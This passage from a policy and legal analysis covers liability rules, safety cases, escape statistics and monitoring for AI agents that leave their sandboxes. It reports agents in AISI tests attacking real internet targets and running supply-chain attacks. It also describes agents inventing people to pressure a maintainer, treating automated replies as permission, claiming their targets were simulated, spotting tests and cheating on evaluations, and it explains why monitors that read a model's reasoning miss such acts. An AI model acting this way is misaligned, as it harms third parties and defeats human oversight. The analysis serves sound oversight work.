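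Florida's suit, which names Sam Altman personally, relies on consumer protection law, so the state does not have to prove that anyone meant to break into a computer. Showing that a company misled its customers may be easier, but it would not compensate an outside organisation for an intrusion.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill that would extend hacking law to the companies behind AI agents. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that they have introduced it. MeriTalk summarises the bill's separate tests for operators and developers.

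| | Operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Runs an agent that causes hacking damage or loss | Fails to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place |
| Mental state | Knowingly runs the agent, which "recklessly" causes the damage | Knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack |
| Consequence | Liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Civil and criminal liability |
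| Court order to stop the conduct | Federal or state attorney general can sue | The same |

A developer testing its own agent seems to be both operator and developer, so both tests could apply. The test for developers doesn't appear to depend on whether they have released the model.

The operator's test is awkward because recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, and it is unclear how a court would find that state of mind in an agent. Hawley's explanation makes more sense because it concerns the user's conduct. He wrote in an op-ed that users would be liable when they "deploy the agents in a reckless way", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. A business that gave an agent administrator passwords against its security team's advice might be reckless in this sense.

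The legal test for developers is closer to negligence. Frontier developers routinely measure their models' hacking abilities, so they would find it hard to deny that they had reason to know. A developer that avoided these measurements would gain little, because a court could still decide that it should have known. Most cases would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

"Reason to know" is a low threshold for a crime. In the op-ed, Hawley described charging companies that know their agents are capable of criminal conduct, but the announced bill also covers those that only had reason to know. Speakers at the October panel warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent broke the law, although some statutes punish recklessness. It would be safer to keep the "reason to know" standard for civil claims and require recklessness for a prison sentence.

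Hawley said his proposal would increase criminal penalties, and Murphy said the heads of AI companies could face prison. Prosecutors would still have to connect an executive to the failure. The person who approved a test might be several levels below the chief executive and might not have known what the agents could access.

The power of the attorneys general to sue may prove more useful than the criminal penalties. They could sue to block an operator or developer that commits, attempts or conspires to commit a hacking offence. If an agent tried and failed to enter a hospital's network, a state might be able to act before another attempt succeeded.

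The bill covers only hacking, but an agent can do harm without breaking into anything. It could delete a customer's files using access the customer gave it, or send the police a false tip.

### The CLAIM Act

A House proposal seems to cover more kinds of harm. On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm done by their agents.

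Third parties are the most exposed to an escape. A customer can read the contract, limit an agent's permissions or choose another supplier, but the owner of a server that the agent enters has made none of these choices and may never have heard of the developer.

The draft also fills a gap in the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan co-sponsors. That bill would fine developers but wouldn't compensate victims. Victims could get compensation through civil suits, though each would first have to discover the intrusion and find the money to go to court.

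### The duty of care debated in the Senate

In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a duty that would apply before anyone was hurt. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Under the proposal, the commerce secretary could ask a company to prove it was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

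In a negligence case, the victim has to show that the company was careless, but this proposal would put the burden of proof on the company. It also would not require an injury or proof of what caused one. A developer would need to have its evidence ready before the secretary asked for it, which could lead it to write a safety case for each large training run.

The proposal's reach is uncertain. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". Cruz described the work as addressing biological and nuclear threats, and a duty limited to those might not cover an agent that hacks another company. The measure would also block state laws on some of the same risks, so unless Congress defined the duty more clearly, a vague federal obligation could replace specific state ones.

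A statutory duty would last longer than a promise. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Richard Blumenthal said companies could stop being "morally bound" by the White House Accord (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). But President Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, so he may not sign a law that creates new ones.

### What a reasonable developer would do

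Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, proposes tracing responsibility through five layers of human choices. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI* describes his paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Each layer suggests something a court could ask about an escaped agent:

1. *Objective*: did the developer reward success without regard to how the agent achieved it?
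2. *Training and alignment*: did the data and feedback encourage the agent to probe other systems?
3. *Deployment*: which permissions and safeguards did the agent have?
4. *Instructions*: what did the user tell it to do, and did anyone try to manipulate it?
5. *Continuing care*: did anyone watch for failures and respond to them?

The first two matter because a training decision can lead to an escape months later, as probably happened in the July breach, and an inquiry limited to the sandbox would not cover that decision.

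Hilbert also argues that a developer can be responsible for a known kind of failure even if it couldn't have predicted the particular output. This is a good answer to the foreseeability defence, which the escapes of 2026 had already weakened.

His framework doesn't specify how much care is enough. Courts often begin with what other companies in the industry do, so Anthropic's advice that testers confirm a sandbox is offline before each run could become a benchmark. An outside audit could also be evidence of care.

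However, following common practice is not always a defence. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about barges lost in a storm, a federal appeals court found tugboats unseaworthy because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners did not supply radios. A court could likewise find an AI company negligent for weak monitoring even if all its competitors' monitoring was equally weak.

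Chris Painter, METR's president, told the Senate hearing that agents work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor them. A court could hardly expect a person to approve every command, but it could ask whether the company had tested its automated monitor and whether someone was available to act on an alarm.

#### The cost of a precaution against the harm it prevents

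Judge Learned Hand gave the classic formula for reasonable care in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Leaving out a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution would reduce the risk without removing it, the test is whether B is less than the expected loss it would prevent.

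Suppose a developer is planning a week-long hacking test. With its usual sandbox, there is a 2% chance that an agent will break into another company and cause a $40 million loss, so the expected loss is $800,000. The developer considers giving each agent a separate package server, and then adding a round-the-clock response team.

| Precaution | Cost | Chance of a break-in | Expected loss prevented | Careless to omit? |
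|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate package servers | $200,000 | Falls from 2% to 0.5% | $600,000 | Yes |
| Response team, added to the servers | $150,000 | Falls from 0.5% to 0.2% | $120,000 | No |

Now suppose agents had already escaped in an earlier test, and the developer should have tripled its estimates of the risk. With the separate servers in place, the response team would reduce the risk from 1.5% to 0.6%. The team would then prevent an expected loss of $360,000, more than twice its cost, so a warning can make an optional precaution required even if the company ignores it.

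Hand's formula is stricter than the FRONTIER Act's standard of adequacy, which a model can meet even if the developer has left out a cheap improvement. But the formula is hard to apply because nobody knows the numbers that go into it. If the loss in the example were $60 million, the response team would be worth its cost even without the earlier escape. A developer has an incentive to choose low estimates, and a jury that knows about the break-in may overestimate how likely it seemed beforehand.

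### Liability without carelessness

Even after the developer installs the separate servers, a 0.5% chance of a break-in remains. If one happens, the victim bears the $40 million loss because the developer has met Hand's test. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties.

The main alternative is strict liability, under which the developer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. In the example, the developer still wouldn't hire the response team, because that would mean spending $150,000 to save $120,000. But it would have to count the remaining risk as a cost of the test. It might then run fewer dangerous tests or move some of them to a simulated network, which negligence law gives it little reason to do.

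That incentive can also do harm. Developers run some hacking tests to find out what a model can do before criminals get access to it, and they might run fewer if they had to pay for every accident. Strict liability is easier to justify when a test could run offline at little extra cost.

Two proposals that predate the July breach would move US law in this direction. The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would make developers liable for harm to businesses and consumers. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) lists strict liability among its grounds for a claim, along with defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty.

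Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would cover negligence and strict liability, and would recognise financial harm as well as physical injury. Recognising financial harm would help victims whose servers were entered but not damaged. If a design was "manifestly unreasonable", victims would not have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

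### Proving the cause

Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove that the developer was careless, but must still connect the harm to the developer's agent. Researchers needed months to link the RubyGems attack to OpenAI. In a negligence case, the victim must also show that the missing precaution would have prevented or reduced the harm. Suppose a developer had no response team, and its agent entered another company's server and deleted a database in four minutes. If even a good team would have needed half an hour to react, the lack of a team did not cause the loss.

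Most of the evidence is in the developer's logs, and a plaintiff may need a court order to see them. A law could require developers to keep these logs. If a developer destroyed the records needed to determine whether a precaution would have worked, the law could also require courts to presume that it would have.

Liability can also discourage openness. Painter urged companies to publish more about unwanted behaviour by their agents, but plaintiffs can use a detailed account of an escape in a lawsuit. Under federal evidence rules, a plaintiff generally can't use a developer's later fixes to its sandbox to prove earlier negligence. No similar rule protects a candid incident report, so a legal duty to publish is probably more reliable than a company's goodwill.

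Responsibility is harder to assign when several parties contributed to the harm. The October panel's examples included a user who deliberately directs an agent to do wrong and an open model that several people have modified. In an earlier statement to senators, the Institute for Law & AI argued that existing law would do too little to deter malicious and criminal misuse. A developer can say that the criminal, whom the victim may never find, caused the harm.

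A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Developers, distributors and deployers could be jointly liable, which normally lets a victim collect the full amount from any one of them. Their final shares would depend on how much each contributed to the harm. Joint liability protects a victim when one company has no money, but it could leave a small deployer paying for a developer's mistake until the two settled their shares.

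### Contracts that move the cost

A developer that loses in court may still be able to recover the money from its customer. The commercial terms that make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes do not bind an outsider whose systems the agent enters, because the outsider never agreed to them. But a contract can require the customer to reimburse the developer for whatever it has to pay. The developer would then have less reason to improve its safeguards, even though it might be the only party able to improve them.

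The Future of Life Institute would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto other businesses. Blackburn's draft is milder and would make terms unenforceable only if they limit liability unreasonably. That would allow a fair division of liability, such as a customer accepting responsibility for the passwords it gives an agent. The AI LEAD Act lets a deployer ask to be dismissed from a case if the developer is available and solvent, so that the claim stays with the developer.

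These rules are not needed when a developer runs its own model on its own machines, because there is no customer to blame. They could matter when another company runs the tests under a contract that may decide who pays for a mistake in the network settings.

### Harms larger than a company can pay

A company can't lose more than it owns, so liability deters it less as the possible harm grows. Suppose a developer worth $1 billion faces a 0.1% chance of causing a $20 billion disaster. The expected harm is $20 million, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 million because it would go bankrupt after paying the first billion. A $5 million precaution that halves the risk would prevent $10 million in expected harm, so omitting it would be careless under Hand's formula, even though it would reduce the company's own expected loss by only $500,000.

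Criminal penalties can help here, since an executive can go to prison even if the company is bankrupt. Compulsory insurance can help by making weak safeguards more expensive for the company. If the developer had to insure the full $20 billion, a premium equal to the expected harm would be $20 million, or $10 million with the precaution. Spending $5 million on the precaution would then save the developer $10 million a year in premiums, if the insurer could check the safeguards and adjust its price.

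The October panel discussed a proposal modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear accidents. The Act requires reactor operators to buy private insurance and makes them all contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than the insurance covers. A similar fund for AI would give each developer a financial interest in its competitors' containment. The companies would probably want to agree on common standards before sharing the risk. Hawley, who opposes giving them an antitrust exemption or a role in writing the rules, might object.

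AI would be harder to insure than a single reactor. Insurers set prices from past losses, and there have been few severe escapes. Customers also run the same model in many places at once, so one fault could produce thousands of claims in a day. The Price-Anderson Act deals with extreme losses partly by limiting what the nuclear industry has to pay. A similar limit for AI might persuade insurers to enter the market, but it would leave victims or taxpayers to bear the losses above it and weaken the incentive to prevent the worst harms.

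## How an assessor would judge a containment framework

An auditor, an insurer, a licensed verifier or a court may have to decide whether a developer's containment is good enough. Each would need to know whether the framework is adequate on paper, whether staff follow it, and whether it works. Each of these requires different evidence, so an assessor who has read every policy may still not know whether the sandbox contains the agent.

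### Documents, records and tests

To judge whether a framework is adequate on paper, an assessor reads it together with the scope statements for recent tests, the network diagrams and the instructions for on-call staff. The assessor checks that these documents cover all five parts of containment and that the commitments are specific enough for a breach to be clear, such as a 30-minute deadline for pausing a run. It also helps to compare the framework with those of other companies. METR had counted twelve companies with published safety policies by December 2025. However, a comparison shows only what is common practice, which may be too weak.

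Logs, permission records and interviews show whether staff follow the framework. Suppose a developer ran 5,000 agent tests in six months. The assessor picks 60 at random and compares each agent's written scope with the permissions it had. If all 60 match, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the 5,000 tests have a mismatch. That conclusion doesn't hold if the developer picks the 60. Interviews can reveal problems that logs omit, such as an engineer who doesn't know whether she may stop an expensive run at night without asking a manager.

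An internal audit team can make these checks between visits from outside assessors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that advanced models may do harm before public deployment, through internal misuse, theft or their own actions. The team should therefore check research runs too.

Only tests can show whether containment works. Testers attack the sandbox, stage escapes to see whether the monitors react, and time how long staff take to stop an agent.

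The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, learned in July 2026 that following normal practice is not enough. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran hacking tests with internet access and without the developers' safety filters, as was common in the field, and some agents then targeted real people. AISI had accepted this risk when models were weaker and did not revisit the decision quickly enough. An assessor reading its records would have found staff following their usual practice, apart from errors in some task prompts.

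### A safety case for one training run

A safety case combines the answers to all three questions in one argument. Since 2024, AISI has used the term for an argument that applies to only one setting, so a safety case for a training run does not cover a later release. OpenAI already requires a safety case for research jobs that run agents.

Suppose a developer plans a ten-day reinforcement learning run in which a model learns to repair faulty software. The model will make 40,000 attempts, each in a separate sandbox with a copy of one repository, a command line and access to a server of approved packages. The top claim of the safety case might be that no agent will act on a system outside the training network, and that if an agent leaves its sandbox, staff will stop it within 30 minutes. The safety case then needs a sub-claim for each part of containment.

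| Part | Sub-claim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised scope | Each agent's permissions match its written scope, and each task has a solution within that scope | Comparison of 300 randomly chosen sandboxes; a worked solution for every task | A sandbox contains a credential that its scope does not list |
| Isolation and permissions | No agent can reach the internet, even if a shared service fails | Connection checks in every type of sandbox; four weeks of attacks by an outside team, which also starts from a compromised package server | Any route from a sandbox or the package server to the internet |
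| Monitoring | Monitors cover every attempt and flag an escape within 10 minutes | 300 staged escapes; a count of attempts against monitoring records | Attempts missing from the records, or a staged escape that no monitor flags in time |
| Stopping | Staff can end every agent, background job and login within 20 minutes of an alert | Unannounced drills, including at night | A job or login that stays active, or a drill that takes longer |
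| Response with governance | A named person can halt the run, and nobody restarts it until staff know why an agent left its scope | Records of earlier incidents; interviews with on-call staff | An earlier run that staff restarted before they found the cause |

If an assessor finds a route from the package server to the internet, the top claim that no agent will act outside containment fails, however good the monitoring is. In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) apply this reasoning generally. They list fifteen dimensions of evidence and limit each claim to the strength of its weakest necessary dimension. An average score could hide a failure in one part behind excellent results in the other four. They also warn that an attack can corrupt the test equipment or the evidence it produces, so the developer in the example should store its monitoring records where the agents can't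 write to them.

Training changes the model, so tests on the first day measure a less capable agent than the one running on the tenth. The developer could save a copy of the model every two days, repeat the staged tests on it and pause if attempts to leave the sandbox become more common. The developer would also need new evidence after adding a tool, extending the time limit or repairing the package server.

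### How many clean runs are enough

An assessor who wants to know how often agents escape can learn little from a few runs without an escape. If each run independently has a probability p of an escape, the chance of n runs in a row without one is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. For large n, it is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is roughly −3.

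If an agent completes 300 test runs without an escape, its escape rate could still be as high as 1%. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 runs without an escape, and each escape in the sample increases the number of runs needed.

| Escapes observed | 95% upper bound | Runs needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
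| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |

An escape rate of even 1 in 10,000 attempts is too high for the hypothetical training run, because its 40,000 attempts would produce four escapes on average. To keep the chance of any escape below 5%, the rate would have to be about 1 in 780,000, and the developer would need some 2.3 million attempts without an escape to demonstrate that rate.

Running this many tests is expensive when the tasks are long. In AISI's hardest network test, the median successful run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million, and 2.3 million runs would cost almost $400 million.

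Assessors can estimate the escape rate with fewer runs by separately measuring how often agents try to leave their scope and how often the barriers fail to stop them. Suppose a thousand or so ordinary runs show that agents try to leave in at most 1 run in 100. Testers then stage 300 realistic attempts, and the barriers stop all of them, so the barriers probably fail less than 1% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives an upper limit of roughly 1 escape in 10,000 runs. This estimate depends on how well the staged attempts match what a new model would try, and testers may not think of everything.

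#### Runs that are not independent

The 3/n rule also fails if the runs influence one another or share a weakness. Suppose the 30,000 runs consist of 100 tasks, each repeated 300 times. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats per task and ρ measures how similar the results of those repeats are, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.1, the 30,000 runs provide about as much information as 970 independent ones. The upper bound is then 0.3%, about thirty times the 0.01% that the rule gives for 30,000 independent runs.

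An unknown flaw in a shared server is worse, because thousands of runs may finish before one agent finds it and others start using it. Something similar happened in AISI's July test, where one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and reused. An assessor should therefore count separate set-ups as well as runs, and not treat any number of runs as proof that a shared service is secure.

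### Whether two monitors are better than one

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of escapes. Out of 1,000 escapes, the first misses 100. If the misses are independent, the second catches 90 of those, so the pair misses 10, or 1%. If the second fails on 60 of the 100, the pair misses 6%. If both miss exactly the same escapes, the pair misses 10%, the same as one monitor alone.

The developer can't work out from each monitor's own miss rate how often both miss the same escape. It has to run both monitors on the same staged escapes and count the ones that neither catches. About 300 staged escapes with no joint miss would support a claim that the pair misses less than 1% of escapes.

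Monitors that rely on the same information are likely to fail together. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that, in AISI's July incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 often justified attacks with invalid claims that its targets were simulated. They note that Anthropic's after-the-event monitor would probably have missed a similar incident at Anthropic, because the model's written reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A second monitor that read the same reasoning might well have missed it too, while one that watched network connections would have had different evidence. OpenAI also says that auditors need techniques beyond reading a model's reasoning.

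The assessor must also check how much of the agents' activity reaches the monitors. METR and Redwood estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the relevant traffic at OpenAI was eligible for monitoring. If escapes were spread evenly across all relevant traffic, a pair of monitors that missed 1% of the escapes in the traffic it monitored would miss about 7% of all escapes at 94% coverage and 26% at 75% coverage.

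### The AI Security Institute's tests

#### The 122 runs of July 2026

AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must break into to find protected data. Sandboxes separated the agents from AISI's systems. The agents had open internet access so they could download tools, and the developers' cyber filters were off so AISI could measure the models' full abilities. The prompt named the networks the agents could attack but, according to OpenAI, did not explain how they could use the internet.

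In 10 of the 122 runs (8%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14%), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The rate differed greatly between models, with Mythos 5 accounting for nine of the ten runs and GPT-5.6 Sol for one.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The five other models together | 44 | 0 | Below 7% (95% upper bound) |

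The interval understates the uncertainty in these figures, because the runs were not independent and most of the actions belonged to one line of activity. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

Scientific American points out that the agents never broke out of their sandboxes, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access. An assessor who tested only whether the sandboxes held would have recorded 122 successes, even though the agents had left their authorised scope.

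The 8% comes from a test in which AISI had removed the filters, the task was very hard, and some faulty prompts led agents to treat it as unsolvable within the permitted scope. It is therefore not an estimate for products that the public uses, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings. The figure is more informative about developers' own hacking tests, which may combine the same conditions.

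#### The simulated test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI then built a test of whether other models would do the same. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 invented hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. A supply-chain attack puts malicious code into software that the real target depends on. Other AI models simulated every response from the agent's tools, so the agent could not reach anything real. AISI ran each challenge five times, with a limit of 200 turns and the cyber filters off.

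GPT-6 Astra carried the attack through to its last stage in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. The margin of error for Astra's 500 runs would be about 4 percentage points if all the runs were independent, and about 9 if the five runs of each challenge always had the same result. In a later study of eight models, Järviniemi and colleagues report 32% for Astra and 7% for Sol, which is consistent with the first results, and 60% for Mythos 5, the highest rate in the study.

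The researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the instructions for the ten challenges that had most often led Astra to attack in early testing. Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. That is a large improvement, but Astra still completed attacks in 8% of runs, so clear instructions do not replace a barrier.

In the same ten challenges, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs. It always received an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated that message as permission. This kind of automatic reply is standard in testing software. An assessor should therefore find out what reply an agent receives when it asks for approval and nobody is there to answer.

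#### Different tests, opposite rankings

OpenAI concluded from its own simulation of internal coding tasks that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but AISI's test ranked the two models the other way round. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in OpenAI's simulation, Astra received 34 higher-severity flags in 54,218 tasks and Sol received 73. Those rates are about 6 and 13 per 10,000, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

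Both results can be correct, because a coding task seldom leaves an agent with a series of failures, an open connection and no obvious way to finish. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a successful test proves a system can do at least what it did in the test, but statistical predictions hold only for tasks drawn from the same set. OpenAI's simulation is probably the better guide to ordinary coding, and AISI's to hard security tests. A developer that runs agents in both settings needs evidence for each.

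Even at Astra's low rate, a million coding tasks would produce about 630 higher-severity flags. Someone would have to review each one, though a flag is not necessarily an escape.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use. The test overstates the risk if the model attacks more freely because it believes its surroundings are fake, and understates it if the model holds back because it believes someone is checking its behaviour.

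Järviniemi and colleagues found signs of both. In 89% of runs, Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for Sol and under 10% for the other six models. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of a behaviour test in only 2% of runs. Newer Anthropic models raised that possibility much more often, and they attacked rarely or never. The researchers can't tell whether these models are better behaved or better at recognising the test, so the 0% attack rate for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 is weak evidence about what it would do in a setting it took to be real.

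Bad behaviour in a simulation is stronger evidence. The researchers recommend that evaluators take it seriously even when the model has written that nothing is real, because models can write the same thing when it is false. In July, Mythos 5 described real people as "personas".

Asking a model what it would do is not a reliable alternative. In a simulated replay of the July incident, the researchers changed the model's notes to make clear that its target was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm someone and was out of scope, but it attacked when they let it continue the task. Even after they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

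Better simulations reduce the problem. Souly and colleagues gave the simulating model extra tools and let it go back and correct mistakes that Astra had noticed. But models can learn a lot from small clues. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out which organisation was testing it, inferred an operator's identity and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research.

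An assessor can also ask the model afterwards what it thought the test was for, and separately report the runs in which its output mentioned suspicion of a test. Neither method is conclusive, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what caused its actions. Records of real work are an important check because they don't depend on a convincing simulation.

### Test networks and real ones

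In December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. An agent had to gain administrative control of the research systems without login credentials. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

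The reasoning behind the 3/n rule also applies to successes. Because GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, we can be 95% confident that it would succeed at least 78% of the time under the same conditions. A developer should therefore not rely on a well-configured internal network to contain an agent this capable once it has left its sandbox.

The test conditions differed from real ones in ways that mostly helped the agents. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, some standard Windows protections were disabled, and no people or AI systems responded to the intrusion. A router mistake also gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended. However, AISI notes that a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the agents' results. The network was also small and, unlike most companies' systems, had no cloud services or real users, though the effect of these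 differences is unknown. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

Singh and colleagues accept that a cyber range can safely produce evidence about attacks, but they do not accept that it can support a claim about deployment by itself. In a safety case, the developer should list each difference between the range and the real network as an assumption and state whether it makes the result look better or worse. If the real network has a response team, for example, the developer needs separate evidence that the team would notice the agent in time.

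Short tests can also understate what an agent can do. AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changes what models appear able to do. In the Astra test, some runs reached their limit before the agent had finished an early stage of the attack, so Souly and colleagues treat the measured rates as lower bounds. An assessor should test agents for as long as the developer plans to run them.

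Someone also has to examine how an agent reached its score before treating it as a measure of skill, because AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

### Time to detection and stop drills

AISI's July incident shows why an assessor should measure detection and stopping separately. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. An alarm went off on the morning of 28 July, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. Faster detection could have shortened the incident by up to three days, while stopping the runs twice as fast would have cut at most half an hour. AISI had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran, so the alarm came from general security monitoring that detected unusual traffic. The NCSC said in August that relying on detection after an incident would not be enough.

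A useful drill measures four intervals:

- from the escape to the alert;
- from the alert to a person's decision to stop;
- from that decision to the agent's last output;
- from the last output to the end of every background job and login.

OpenAI's 35-second figure for Control Room covers most of the third interval. In the company's September incident, nearly all of the delay came between the alert and the shutdown, and a drill that begins when someone presses the stop button would have missed it. A drill should therefore begin with a harmless staged escape, without warning the on-call staff, and some drills should be at night or on a holiday.

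Ten successful drills in a row would show, with 95% confidence, only that the stop fails less than about 26% of the time. Showing a failure rate below 5% would take 59 successful drills in a row. A developer could test the automatic parts every day and the human response less often. It should report the slowest response time as well as the average, since most of the harm may occur during one very slow response.

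Past incidents make detection look faster than it is, because they include only the escapes that someone found. Developers should therefore search old logs with new monitoring tools, as AISI is now doing with its past evaluations. Near misses would provide more data than escapes, which are rare. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the UK intends to amend a cybersecurity bill to cover reporting of near misses as well as serious incidents.

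### Who could do the assessing

#### Access

Outside evaluators often have limited time, information and access to the model, which makes it easier to miss or exaggerate a danger. AISI had unusually good access for its study of the July incident, including the ability to read the models' full reasoning and switch off their cyber filters. Because some transcripts were sensitive, it agreed with Anthropic that a few researchers on each side would see everything while a larger group worked from redacted versions. Other assessors could use the same arrangement when a company worries that its secrets will leak.

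But AISI depends on voluntary agreements. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Anthropic had told AISI that nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review. In October, the UK's AI minister confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A law that relied on one foreign evaluator would need a substitute for periods when that evaluator could not get access to new models.

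An assessor also needs access to the company, not just the model. AISI can measure how often a model tries to leave its scope, but it can't learn from that whether the developer's package server has a route to the internet. To check this, an assessor needs network diagrams, permission records, staff interviews and approval to test the developer's own systems. METR and Redwood had something closer to this access in their pilot at OpenAI.

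#### Competence

Containment assessments require knowledge of computer security, AI models, statistics and auditing, and few people know all four. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a case that required more than one of these fields. Testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and at first thought attackers could not use either. They changed their minds only after further work that combined conventional security with knowledge of how attackers manipulate AI agents. A quick review by a specialist in only one of those areas might have ended with the first conclusion.

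Experienced testers also make mistakes. AISI misconfigured some task prompts in July and a router in Zero Energy. So an assessor that runs powerful agents needs its own containment framework and someone to check it. AISI, for example, is sharing its July transcripts with METR for an independent review.

Assessors' work may become harder. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that understanding why they act as they do is getting harder.

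#### Who pays

An assessor has a reason to please the developer that hired it, even under rules against fees that depend on the result, such as those in California's SB 813. A stronger arrangement would have developers pay into a common fund and let a public body assign an assessor to each company for a fixed term. The developer could object to a conflict of interest but could not choose a more lenient assessor.

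A publicly funded evaluator doesn't need to win customers, but it faces other pressures. Its government may want the domestic AI industry to succeed, and if its access to models is voluntary, it may fear that a harsh report would end that access. AISI published its results on Astra even though they undercut OpenAI's account of the model as better behaved, which is good evidence of AISI's independence. That independence would be more secure if the law guaranteed access.

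#### What existing bodies can do

| Body | What it can assess now | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Models' abilities and behaviour; some companies' monitors | Voluntary access |
| US CAISI | Models' abilities; the security of some AI products | Voluntary access |
| METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire | Parts of OpenAI's monitoring, training and alignment work | Agreements with one company, each for part of the work |
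| California's independent verification organisations | Nothing yet | State criteria not due until May 2027 |

Assessors are best prepared to check whether staff follow the framework. Ordinary auditors know how to sample records and interview employees, though they would need technical help to interpret an agent's permissions. Specialists can test whether containment works, but each test applies only to particular models and settings, and nobody can yet run enough tests to rule out rare escapes.

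There is still no agreed standard for judging whether a framework is adequate on paper, although this looks like the easiest question to assess. Two competent assessors could read the same framework and disagree about whether a 30-minute response is fast enough. A regulator could settle such points for basic controls now, for example by requiring internet access to be off by default, complete monitoring records and regular stop drills.

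## The July 2026 breach tested against each version of the duty

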